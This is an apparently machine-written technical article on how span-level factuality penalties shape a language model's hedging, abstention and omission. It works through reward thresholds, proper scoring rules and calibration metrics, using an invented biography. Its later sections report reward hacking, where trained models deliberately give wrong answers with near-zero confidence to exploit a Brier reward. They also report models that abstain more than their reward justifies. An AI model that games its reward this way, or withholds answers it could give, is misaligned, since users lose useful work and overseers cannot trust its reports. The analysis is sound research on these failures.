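# Calibrated or blanket hedging after span-level factuality training

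## Claims, hedges and span-level penalties

Factuality training aims to make a language model's statements true. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further on its own answers, making good ones more likely and bad ones less likely. In the simplest form of this second stage, they use a *whole-response reward*, a single training score shared by all the words in an answer. Since 2023, several research groups have instead located the wrong words, such as a date or an employer in an otherwise sound biography, and applied a *span-level penalty*, a negative training signal attached to those words.

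A model can avoid such a penalty by getting the date right. If it does not know the date, it can flag that date as uncertain, hedge the whole answer, leave the date out, or refuse the question. These options differ greatly in how useful they are to a reader, and it is not obvious from the penalty alone which of them the model will learn in training.

### Why long answers mix true and false claims

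A *claim* is the smallest statement in an answer that someone can check on its own. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) calls this unit an "atomic fact". Its annotators split machine-written biographies into atomic facts and checked each one against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a sentence is often too large for a single verdict. Wikipedia supported 58% of ChatGPT's facts overall, but the share fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became more obscure. Facts near the end of a biography were supported less often than those near the beginning.

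Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, conclude that accuracy declines in longer responses because the model uses up the facts it knows well and moves on to ones it knows less well. GPT-4o's share of supported facts fell from 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in 500-word ones. To test whether early errors cause later ones, the researchers altered facts in the opening sentence, such as a birth date, and let the model continue. The rest of the text was about as accurate (91.2%) as it was after an unaltered opening (90.8%). Accuracy dropped more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several. The error rates come from models of 2023 and 2024 and are a poor guide to current systems, but the mechanism would apply to any model that has to write at length about a subject it only partly knows.

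Errors are even sparser when counted by token (a word or piece of a word). In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined how Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered financial questions with a reference document attached. On average, 2.77% of the tokens in an answer were wrong. But when the model answered the same question eight times, at least one answer contained an error in 94.7% of cases.

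### From a verdict to a training signal

The *verifier* is the person, model or search pipeline that judges whether some source supports each claim. A claim can be true even if the verifier's source doesn't support it. Zhao and colleagues cite a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly names the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's own Wikipedia page does not mention the director, so a verifier that reads only that page marks the claim as unsupported. On 786 facts with human labels, the automated FActScore method matched the labels 70% of the time, and a method that adds a Google search matched them 89% of the time. If a verifier marks true claims as unsupported, training with it penalizes some true words.

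In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring text becomes more probable. The adjustment for each word depends on its *advantage*, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines as the benefit of an action relative to the average action in the same situation. A positive advantage raises the probability of a word in its context, a negative one lowers it, and zero does neither.

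Group relative policy optimisation, a common algorithm, calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting its group's average reward from its own reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, state this formula and credit the method to *DeepSeek-Math*. If one answer in four is free of errors and earns 1, while the other three earn 0, every word of the error-free answer gets an advantage of about +1.73, and every word of the others gets about −0.58, including the correct words. Li, Guo and colleagues argue that penalising correct words this way can teach a model to write short, cautious answers. Some of this penalty is noise that should cancel out over many samples, because the same true words also appear in answers that score well.

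Span-level methods differ in how narrowly they aim:

- Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked people to mark the exact span of each error. The annotators often disagreed about where an error began and ended but mostly agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual one, so the factuality reward goes to the sentence, at its last token.
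- Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, have the model split its own answer into claims and check them against retrieved documents. The reward for each claim sits on the token where the claim ends.
- Li and Ng check the model's reasoning sentence by sentence. If an answer has a positive advantage but one of its sentences contradicts the evidence, they flip the sign for the tokens of that sentence.
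- BALTO is the narrowest. For the false claim "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", it penalises only "11.4%".

BALTO also rewards supported tokens. Each wrong token gets −1, and the supported tokens evenly split a positive reward equal in size to the total penalty. In an answer with 3 wrong tokens and 60 supported ones, each supported token gets +0.05. The stated reason for the reward is that penalties alone may push a model towards shorter or emptier answers.

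The position of the penalty affects what a model can learn from it. If the employer in "She taught at Leeds" is wrong, a penalty on "Leeds" alone makes that word less likely after "She taught at", but it does not directly encourage a "probably" earlier in the sentence. A penalty at the end of the sentence also lowers the advantage of the opening words, because the algorithm that Wu and colleagues use computes each word's advantage from the rewards that come after it. The model may then learn not to mention employers at all. These are inferences from the formulas, not measurements of hedging.

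A *hedge* is wording that lowers the stated confidence in a claim, in words ("probably") or numbers ("60%"). Verifiers treat hedges differently. Wen and colleagues use separate labels for "hedged correct" and "hedged wrong" claims, while BALTO sorts claims only into supported and unsupported. Adding "probably" to a claim can therefore change the reward under Wen and colleagues' scheme but not under BALTO's.

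### One biography, four rewrites

Suppose a model is asked about Edda Marwick, an invented botanist, and writes: "Edda Marwick was a botanist. She came from Aberdeen. She taught at Leeds. She studied mosses. She died in 1952." In this example, she actually taught at Durham and died in 1957, so two of the five claims are false, but they are worded as confidently as the other three. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) treats confident errors as the more dangerous kind because they give the reader no cue to check.

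| Rewrite | Text | True claims hedged | False claims hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective hedges | Edda Marwick was a botanist. She came from Aberdeen. She may have taught at Leeds. She studied mosses. I think she died in 1952, but I'm not sure. | 0 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| A hedge on every claim | Edda Marwick was probably a botanist. She probably came from Aberdeen. She probably taught at Leeds. She probably studied mosses. She probably died in 1952. | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
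| Omission | Edda Marwick was a botanist. She came from Aberdeen. She studied mosses. | 0 of 3 | none left |
| Abstention | I don't know enough about Edda Marwick to answer. | none left | none left |

With selective hedges, the reader can use three claims immediately and knows which two to look up. The doubtful claims still have some value. For example, 1952 is only five years off, which narrows a search.

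The version that hedges every claim contains the same information about Marwick and warns the reader that something may be wrong. But the reader has to check all five claims to find the two wrong ones, or learn to ignore the word "probably", in which case the errors are as dangerous as they were in the original.

*Omission* means leaving a claim out of an answer that the model otherwise gives. The third version leaves the reader with no false beliefs, but it gives no sign that the model had a guess about her career, and it doesn't help someone who needs the year of her death. *Abstention*, declining to answer the question at all, makes the gap clearer but also leaves out three true claims. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, object to abstention because it leaves the user with no plausible claims and no idea how likely each one is.

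Researchers draw the line between hedging and abstention in different places. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, defines abstention as refusal to answer but puts expressions of uncertainty on the same spectrum. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tells its automated judge to count "I am not sure" as an abstention. Under that rule, a heavily hedged biography containing five claims and an outright refusal could both count as abstentions. A rise in "abstention" after training is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the term was defined.

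The question about span-level penalties is which of the four rewrites a model's answers to the same prompts move towards after training. Answering it requires measuring how often the model answers, how many claims its answers contain, and what share of the true claims and of the false claims are hedged. A single accuracy figure is not enough. Omission raises the share of supported claims in Marwick's biography from 60% to 100%, and FActScore excludes abstentions from its average. If the checker removes hedges before judging, both hedged versions stay at 60%. Accuracy also rises if the model simply learns to write "Durham", which is the best result but involves no change in caution.

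### The model's doubt and the truth

The selective version above is idealised because it hedges exactly the false claims. A model has no access to the verifier's verdicts when it writes. If it is sure about Leeds and unsure about the mosses, and hedges accordingly, it will hedge the true claim about the mosses and leave the false one about Leeds unhedged.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, call such an answer *faithful*, meaning that its wording matches the model's confidence whether or not the model is right. They define a claim's decisiveness as the probability that a reader would give it from the wording alone. To measure the model's confidence in the claim, they ask it the same question 20 more times and subtract the share of new answers that contradict the claim from one. Faithfulness is one minus the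 average gap between decisiveness and confidence over all the claims in the answer. If one answer in 20 contradicts "Leeds", the model's confidence is 0.95, so the flat statement "She taught at Leeds" is almost perfectly faithful even though it is false. A hedge on a true claim can also be faithful. *MetaFaith* (2025) uses the example of an answer that calls Obama an American politician, "possibly born in 1961". The year is correct, but the hedge is faithful if the model's other answers disagree about it.

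Calibrated hedging should reflect how often a model's claims are true rather than how consistently the model repeats them. If a model repeats itself 95% of the time on some kind of claim, and 30% of those claims are false, it should express about 70% confidence in them. Band and colleagues call a model's text calibrated if it lets readers make calibrated predictions. For example, when a doctor reads diagnoses as 60% likely, 60% of them should turn out to be right.

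Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a model which attaches 60% confidence to every answer, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help the reader tell which answers are right. Marwick's biography with "60% sure" on each of its five claims would be an example. *Calibrated hedging*, in the useful sense, needs stated confidence that matches how often such claims are true and varies from claim to claim. *Blanket hedging* covers true and false claims alike, so it does not show which are doubtful.

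The 2026 paper includes a simulation of short factual questions, with a confidence signal about as informative as those in published studies. In the simulation, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant discarding 52% of the correct ones. Hedging doubtful answers instead of withholding them keeps the correct ones, but neither approach removes errors that the model is confident about. The paper calls these "honest mistakes" and argues that only more knowledge can remove them.

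Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether the wording of 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reflects their confidence. For each model, they defined the meaning of a phrase such as "I think" as the model's average confidence over all the sentences in which it used that phrase. These averages were fairly stable within a task but less so across tasks, and different phrases had similar averages. Most models ranked the phrases consistently, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between sentences with a hedge and sentences without one. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation across tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The presence of a hedge may therefore carry some information in current models, but the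 choice between "possibly" and "probably" carries rather little.

A span-level penalty depends on what the verifier labels as true or false, and the model has to predict it from its internal state and the prompt. Training might make the model's wording track its uncertainty more closely. It might also teach a simpler rule, such as hedging every employer and every date because such claims are often wrong. On Marwick's biography, that rule would produce exactly the selective version in the table, even if the model had no particular uncertainty about Leeds.

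## What each reward makes it best to say

Suppose a model believes a claim with probability *p*. It can assert the claim, hedge it or leave it out, and reinforcement learning pushes it towards whichever option earns the most reward on average. We can therefore calculate which behaviour a reward favours before training. Training doesn't always reach that optimum, and some of the experiments below fell well short of it. Calculations without a named source are illustrations with invented payoffs.

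### Thresholds for a single claim

Suppose the reward is +1 for a true claim, −3 for a false one and 0 for an omitted one. Asserting a claim that has probability *p* of being true then earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3 on average. This is positive only when *p* is above 0.75, so the model should assert claims above that threshold and omit the rest. In general, a penalty of *k* for a false claim puts the threshold at *k*/(1 + *k*).

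If true claims earn nothing, asserting a claim has an expected reward of −3(1 − *p*), which is negative unless the model is certain the claim is true. Omitting the claim earns zero, so an answer with no claims gets the best expected score. A separate reward for content can offset this. If every claim, true or false, earns 0.3 for helpfulness, asserting it is better than omitting it when *p* is above 0.9. BALTO's reward for supported tokens has a similar purpose.

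The result for hedged claims depends on how the verifier scores them:

- If the verifier ignores hedges, a hedged claim earns the same as an asserted one. The model has no reason to start hedging or to stop.
- If a hedged truth earns the full +1 and a hedged error costs nothing, a hedged claim earns *p* on average. That is never less than the 4*p* − 3 for asserting it or the 0 for omitting it, so the model loses nothing by hedging everything.
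- If a hedged truth earns +0.5 and a hedged error costs 0.5, a hedged claim earns *p* − 0.5. This beats omission when *p* is above 0.5 and beats assertion when *p* is below about 0.83. The model should omit claims below 0.5, hedge those in between and assert those above 0.83.

The table applies these rewards to the biography of Edda Marwick, with invented beliefs for each claim. As before, the claims about Leeds and 1952 are false.

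| Claim | *p* | Penalty only | +1 or −3, hedges ignored | Hedged errors free | Hedges pay +0.5 or −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was a botanist | 0.98 | omit | assert | hedge | assert |
| Came from Aberdeen | 0.9 | omit | assert | hedge | assert |
| Studied mosses | 0.8 | omit | assert | hedge | hedge |
| Taught at Leeds | 0.6 | omit | omit | hedge | hedge |
| Died in 1952 | 0.3 | omit | omit | hedge | omit |

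Only the reward in the last column leads to selective hedging. Even there, one of the two hedges is on a true claim (the one about mosses), and the answer omits the death year.

Hedging is worthwhile at some level of belief only if it cuts the penalty by a larger proportion than it cuts the reward. Suppose a hedged truth earns +0.5 and a hedged error costs 1.5, half the +1 and −3 for an asserted claim. When the model's belief in a claim is above 0.75, asserting it earns twice as much on average as hedging it. Below 0.75, both options lose points on average and omission is better. A model that maximises its reward will therefore never hedge, even though the verifier scores hedged claims differently from asserted ones.

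These thresholds also assume that the model has a separate, accurate belief about each claim. In training, the best choice depends on how often claims are true among those the model can't tell apart. If 60% of its statements about employers are true and it can't tell which, the last reward in the table averages 0.1 for hedging an employer and −0.6 for asserting one, so it should hedge every employer. If it can't tell any of its claims apart and 60% of them are true, it should hedge all of them. Blanket hedging can therefore come from a lenient reward or from a model that can't tell well enough which of its claims are wrong, and changing the reward values only helps with the first.

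### Tests that state a confidence target

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

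OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article on the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but with a penalty of one point per error, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4. Both scores are below zero, the score for never answering, though nobody had told either model about such a penalty.

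Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The penalty is 1 for a confidence target *t* of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The paper gives 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) They want these targets in mainstream benchmarks as well as hallucination tests, since otherwise a cautious model would still lose on the leaderboards that developers care about.

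They also argue for stating the target openly. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does better under a harsh penalty and a bold one under a mild penalty, so no single model is best. If the target is stated, the model can adjust to it. They call this *behavioral calibration*, which means that at each target the model answers when it is at least that confident and abstains otherwise. An evaluator can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates across targets, without needing the model to give a probability.

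Their analysis is mainly about single questions. They fit biographies into it by counting any response with at least one falsehood as an error, but add that it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination. Suppose a model can include five independent claims in a biography, each with a 0.9 chance of being true. If the whole answer is rewarded +1 when every claim is true and −3 otherwise, including all five scores −0.64 on average, because the chance that they are all true is only 0.59. The best option is to include just one claim, which scores +0.6 on average. If the same rewards apply to each claim separately, including all five scores +3 on average. Scoring by claim therefore removes a strong incentive to keep answers short. The paper mentions hedging and omitting details as other ways to signal uncertainty but does not work out rewards for them.

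### Whether training finds the threshold

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models with +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a reward *r*, which they varied, for "I don't know". If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so the model should answer when *p* is above (1 + *r*)/2. The questions came from medical entrance exams and had four options plus "I don't know".

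| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold for answering | Abstention, Granite 2B | Abstention, Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

Abstention rises with the reward, as it should. At a threshold of 0.25, even a random guess among four options scores as well on average as abstaining, and neither model abstained.

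Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly before training. If it could not tell which of its answers were right, its best policy would be to answer everything at the first two settings and nothing at the last two. The results are close to that. It was somewhat selective at *r* = 0, where about 71% of the answers it still gave were right, but the test set had only about 100 questions, so that is roughly 15 out of 21 answers.

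Qwen was more selective. At *r* = 0.3, it abstained on 41% of the questions and was right on 82% of the rest, up from 67.5% before training. But at *r* = 0 it was right on 67% of the questions it answered, so its abstentions had removed about the same share of right answers as of wrong ones.

On mathematics problems with open answers, Granite said "I don't know" 0.03% of the time before reinforcement learning and 0% afterwards. Jha and colleagues attribute this to insufficient exploration, because the algorithm can only reinforce an answer that the model sometimes produces. A model that almost never hedges a date could have the same problem. They then fine-tuned the model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the correct answers, and repeated the reinforcement learning with *r* = −0.5. This version abstained on 39% of the problems, was right on 35% and wrong on 26%.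 Its average reward was about −0.1, whereas the version that never abstained would have averaged 0.32 under the same reward scheme, so the new version abstained far more than its reward justified.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model on the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues had proposed for tests. For each mathematics problem, they drew a target at random between 0 and 1, told Qwen3-4B what it was, and applied the matching penalty. The model should have learned to answer less often as the target rose, but its refusal rate barely changed. It refused too often at a target of 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and still gave wrong answers at a target of 1. The researchers attribute this to noisy optimisation, in which the model struggles to learn one strategy for all targets.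 They described these experiments as preliminary and switched to a different reward.

### Rewarding an honest probability

Instead of choosing between a few options, a model can attach a number to its answer. A *proper scoring rule* is a score whose expected value is highest when the stated probability is the true one. The Brier score is the best-known example. If the model states confidence *c*, it loses (1 − *c*)² when the claim is true and *c*² when it is false. As a reward, the expected score is

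−*p*(1 − *c*)² − (1 − *p*)*c*² = −(*c* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term doesn't depend on *c*, and the squared term is smallest when *c* = *p*, so the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence matches its actual confidence. At *p* = 0.6, the expected reward is −0.24 for stating 60% and −0.4 for stating 100%.

Some reasonable-looking scores don't have this property. If the model loses 1 − *c* on a true claim and *c* on a false one, its expected score at *p* = 0.6 is −0.48 if it says 60% and −0.4 if it says 100%. A model trained on this score learns to say 100% whenever it believes a claim is more likely true than false.

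Wu, Liu and colleagues derive a Brier-type reward from the confidence targets. They first rescale the payoffs to +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2*t* − 1 for abstaining, which leaves the threshold at *t*. The model no longer sees a target. It gives an answer with a confidence *c*, which counts as an answer for targets below *c* and as an abstention for targets above it. The reward is the average payoff over all targets between 0 and 1, which is 2*c* − *c*² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one. This equals the Brier score plus one point for being right, so the model gains from being correct as well as from being honest about its chances.

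This version trained much better. The researchers tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and compared it with the same model trained only to be correct. They measured discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The confidence reward raised AUROC from 0.79 to 0.90. It also cut the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 0.56 to 0.18. Accuracy did not fall (36% before, 40% after). GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems, but its AUROC was only 0.71.

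The gains partly carried over to SimpleQA, although the training had included no factual questions. AUROC rose from 0.56 in the original model to 0.70, and the calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. The model got only about 6% of the answers right, so an error of 0.46 means its stated confidence was still far too high.

Both tests use short answers with one verdict each. The same researchers also had the model write mathematical solutions in steps and give a confidence for each step. They had no step labels during training, so they combined the step confidences into one number and scored it against the final answer. With multiplication, the model can state 80% confidence in every step of a wrong ten-step solution, making each step look fairly safe, and still arrive at an overall confidence of 11%. Taking the lowest confidence instead encourages the model to find the weakest step. With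 GPT-5 as judge of the steps, the AUROC was 0.62 for the original model, 0.74 with multiplication and 0.79 with the lowest confidence. The calibration error with the lowest confidence was 0.26, so the model was better at ranking its steps than at estimating how likely each was to be right. Steps in a proof also depend on one another, whereas the facts in a biography are mostly independent.

### Silence and padding

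In these experiments, someone other than the model chose the question. When the model writes a biography, it chooses which claims to make, and a proper scoring rule does not determine that choice.

An honest model earns −*p*(1 − *p*) per claim under the Brier score. This is zero when the model is certain and negative otherwise, with a minimum of −0.25 at *p* = 0.5. If the reward adds up the scores of all claims, saying nothing earns 0, which is at least as good as any answer. If the reward averages the scores, the best answer contains only the claim the model is most sure of. Both versions reward honest confidence but encourage the model to say very little.

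A bonus for each claim creates the opposite problem. With a bonus of 0.25, the model never loses by making another claim. "Marwick taught at Leeds, 60% sure" earns 0.01 on average. "Marwick was a human being, 100% sure" earns 0.25, and "Marwick was an astronaut, 1% sure" earns almost exactly the same. The highest-scoring biography would be almost perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, because it would be full of trivial statements and claims that the model knows are false and honestly marks with very low confidence.

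The model could receive a bonus of 1 for true claims only, as in the reward Wu, Liu and colleagues derived. A claim with honest confidence then earns *p*² on average: 0.36 for Leeds, 1 for being human and 0.0001 for being an astronaut. This removes most of the incentive to pad with false claims but keeps the incentive to pad with safe ones. A length limit would force the model to choose between claims, but trivial claims would still earn more than the Leeds claim.

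One way around this is to score answers to questions that someone else has set. Suppose the trainer asks whether Marwick studied mosses, and a reader who has seen the biography gives a probability. If the biography doesn't mention mosses, the reader might say 50% and score −0.25. If it conveys the model's belief of 0.8, the expected score is −0.16. In general, honestly stating a belief of *p* improves the expected score by (*p* − 0.5)² compared with leaving it out. Extra claims about being human or an astronaut gain nothing, because no question asks about them, and a biography that hedges everything at 50% does no better than an empty one. Band and colleagues' reader-based reward, a log score, builds on this idea. The method depends on the choice of questions, because the model has no reason to include the date of her death if no question concerns it.

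### Training against the theory

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, studied a related failure in single answers. Under the Brier score, a model that is 40% likely to solve a problem earns −0.24 on average if it tries its best and states 40% confidence. If it writes nonsense and states a confidence near zero, it earns almost 0. They call this *confidence reward hacking* and prove that a proper scoring rule avoids it if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one even at the lowest confidence. The plain Brier score fails this condition because, at zero confidence, a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0, but it meets the condition if every right answer earns one extra point.

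They then trained Qwen 2.5, a model with three billion parameters, on several rewards. The second column of the table gives the chance of success below which a deliberately wrong answer is the better choice. The other columns give accuracy after training on hard questions from BigMath and easy questions from DeepMath, both mathematics sets, and on easy questions from a version of HotpotQA, a reading task, with some sources removed.

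| Reward | Wrong answer pays below | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 32% | 53% | 63% |
| Brier score only | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness + log score | 0.65 | 27% | 0% | 20% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier score | 0.5 | 32% | 0% | 53% |
| Correctness + Brier score | never | 31% | 51% | 63% |
| Brier–log hybrid | never | 32% | 33% | 61% |

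The log score in the third row is another proper scoring rule, and it penalizes confident errors very heavily. The hybrid in the last row is also proper and does not reward wrong answers.

When trained with the Brier score alone, the model gave up on being right, which is the theoretical optimum for that reward. The results for the rewards with an intermediate threshold were mixed. On HotpotQA-Modified, the model trained with twice the Brier score lost 16% of its accuracy on easy questions but more than half on hard ones (from 21% to 10%), which fits the prediction that it gives up where its chances are poor. On DeepMath, it gave up on everything, including easy questions that it would otherwise have solved about half the time. On BigMath, it kept trying even on hard questions, although it solved only a third of them and would have received a higher reward by giving up on many.

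The hybrid removed the incentive for wrong answers, but its accuracy on the easy DeepMath questions was still 20 points lower than with correctness alone. The payoffs therefore show which failures to look for, but how far a model moves towards them also depends on the data and training details.

Calibration also varied between rewards that should have led to the same result. All strictly proper rules make honest confidence the best choice, but they differ in how heavily they punish overconfidence and underconfidence. Tan and colleagues found that, for most combinations of model and dataset, rules with milder penalties for overconfidence tended to leave the models more overconfident. The exception was a Qwen 3 model on DeepMath, where it often broke the required answer format.

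In all of these results, the models gave one answer per question, and the grader marked it right or wrong. The results support the worry about silence and padding only by analogy, since the models could not choose how many claims to make. They do show that small models can find and exploit the advantage a proper scoring rule gives to claims that are certainly false.

### Whether the hedge gets any credit

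Even a well-designed payoff can fail to teach hedging if the training signal doesn't reach the hedge. Suppose a model writes "She probably taught at Leeds", "Leeds" is wrong, and the penalty for that mistake is 0.5 with a hedge and 3 without one. If the algorithm applies the penalty only to "Leeds", the earlier word "probably" gets an advantage of zero, so the smaller penalty does not directly make the model choose it more often. Training might still change how often the model hedges, because the same parameters produce all the words, but the reward does not determine whether it hedges more or less.

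Credit does reach the hedge if the algorithm passes later rewards back to earlier words, as the one Wu, Hu and colleagues used in 2023 does. With *p* = 0.6 and the payoffs that reward selective hedging, following "She" with "probably" leads to an average reward of 0.1, and following it with "taught" leads to −0.6. If the model hedges 20% of the time, its average reward is −0.46. The advantage is then +0.56 for "probably" and −0.14 for "taught", so training makes the hedge more common. If the verifier ignores hedges, both continuations lead to the same average reward, so the model learns nothing about hedging even when the algorithm passes rewards back.

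Word order also matters. In "She taught at Leeds, I think", the hedge follows the mistake, so a penalty on "Leeds" comes too early to count towards the hedge. A reward at the end of the claim can count towards every word in it. Wen and colleagues place their rewards there and label hedged claims separately, so their design has most of what is needed to teach hedging.

A whole-response reward also affects every hedge, but with a lot of noise. In the example, hedging the Leeds claim raises the average score by 0.7. If the answer asserts four other claims, each with a 0.8 chance of being true and scoring +1 if true and −3 if false, their combined score has a standard deviation of 3.2, so the benefit of the hedge would show up only over many samples.

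Some algorithms reduce such noise with a *critic*, a second network that estimates at each word how much reward is still to come. Ideally, the estimate would drop as soon as the model writes something wrong. Wu, Liu and colleagues found that in mathematical solutions it dropped when the model ran into a contradiction, not at the earlier step that had caused it. Their critic was predicting whether the final answer would be right, so a critic trained on a reward for each claim might do better. Unless it does, a method that relies on a critic to find the doubtful claim could blame a later sentence instead.

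## Telling selective from indiscriminate hedging in the text

A reward's incentives only suggest what a model may learn, so an evaluator has to check the model's answers, comparing the hedge on each claim with whether the claim is true. The evaluator splits each answer into claims, verifies them, assigns each one a confidence level, and calculates scores from the results.

### From an answer to a list of claims

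For three sentences of the selectively hedged biography of Edda Marwick, the list could look like this, with invented confidence values for the hedges.

| Claim | Hedge in the text | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marwick studied mosses | none | true | 1.0 |
| Marwick taught at Leeds | "may have" | false | 0.5 |
| Marwick died in 1952 | "I think", "I'm not sure" | false | 0.4 |

The hedge needs its own column because a language model usually does the splitting and may drop the hedge. If the list contains only "Marwick taught at Leeds", a claim that the original text flagged as doubtful turns into a confident error. *MedScore* (2025), a method for checking medical answers, treats this as a splitting mistake, and its annotators looked for claims that had lost a condition or modifier from the original sentence. The splitter in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual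 Claims* (2025) brackets content it inferred from context, because that content is less reliable than what the sentence states. A splitter could set hedges apart in the same way.

The closest evidence on how often hedges get lost comes from paraphrasing. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models, including versions of Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.5, rephrase single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. Another model then compared how certain each original and its paraphrase sounded. Certainty changed in 38% to 64% of the scientific sentences and 24% to 38% of the radiology ones, depending on the model. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Changing the prompt reduced the problem but did not remove it. Splitting an answer into claims is a different task, but if splitters have the same bias, evaluators will find fewer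 hedges than the answers contain.

The evaluator also needs a rule for which claims a hedge covers. In "She may have taught at Leeds and studied mosses", the hedge could apply to one claim or both, and an opening line such as "I'm not certain about her career" could apply to several sentences. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) cites older work on this problem, such as BioScope, a collection of texts in which annotators marked each expression of uncertainty and the words it covers.

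In the second step, the verifier should judge the claim without its hedge. "Marwick may have taught at Leeds" is very hard to refute, so a verifier that reads the whole sentence could mark it true even if she never taught there. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, told their grading model to ignore linguistic cues for this or a similar reason. The evaluation still has to consider the hedges afterwards, because accuracy alone doesn't reflect them.

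For the third step, the evaluator can read a number such as "60%" directly from the text. Converting phrases to numbers requires a table, which introduces other problems. A simpler option is to record only whether each claim has a hedge.

### Five scores for the same list

Suppose the list has *N* claims. Claim *i* has confidence *c*ᵢ, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

- **Expected calibration error (ECE).** The evaluator sorts the claims into bins by confidence. If bin *b* holds *n*_b claims, with average confidence *conf*_b and a share *acc*_b of true claims, then ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |*acc*_b − *conf*_b|. Zero is best.
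- **Brier score.** This is the squared loss from the reward above, averaged over all claims: (1/*N*) Σ (*c*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)². Zero is best here too.
- **AUROC.** The evaluator pairs every true claim with every false one. AUROC is the share of pairs in which the true claim has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking gives 1.
- **Hedge precision.** This is the share of hedged claims that are false.
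- **Hedge recall.** This is the share of false claims that have a hedge.

Suppose four models each write 100 claims, 80 of them true. Model A gives every claim 80% confidence. Model B gives 95% to 80 claims, of which 76 are true, and 20% to the other 20, of which 4 are true. Model C divides its claims into the same two groups as B but gives 60% to the first group and 40% to the second. Model D gives every claim 100%. Any confidence below 90% counts as a hedge.

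| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Hedge precision | Hedge recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 80% on everything | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 20% | 100% |
| B: 95% or 20% | 0 | 0.07 | 0.875 | 80% | 80% |
| C: 60% or 40% | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.875 | 20% | 100% |
| D: 100% on everything | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 | no hedges | 0% |

B's ECE is zero because its confidence matches its accuracy at both levels, 95% (76 of 80 claims are true) and 20% (4 of 20). Its AUROC compares each of the 80 true claims with each of the 20 false ones, which gives 1,600 pairs. The true claim has the higher confidence in 76 × 16 = 1,216 pairs, and another 368 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is (1,216 + 184) / 1,600 = 0.875.

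Model A hedges indiscriminately and Model B hedges selectively, yet both have a perfect ECE. ECE alone therefore can't expose blanket hedging.

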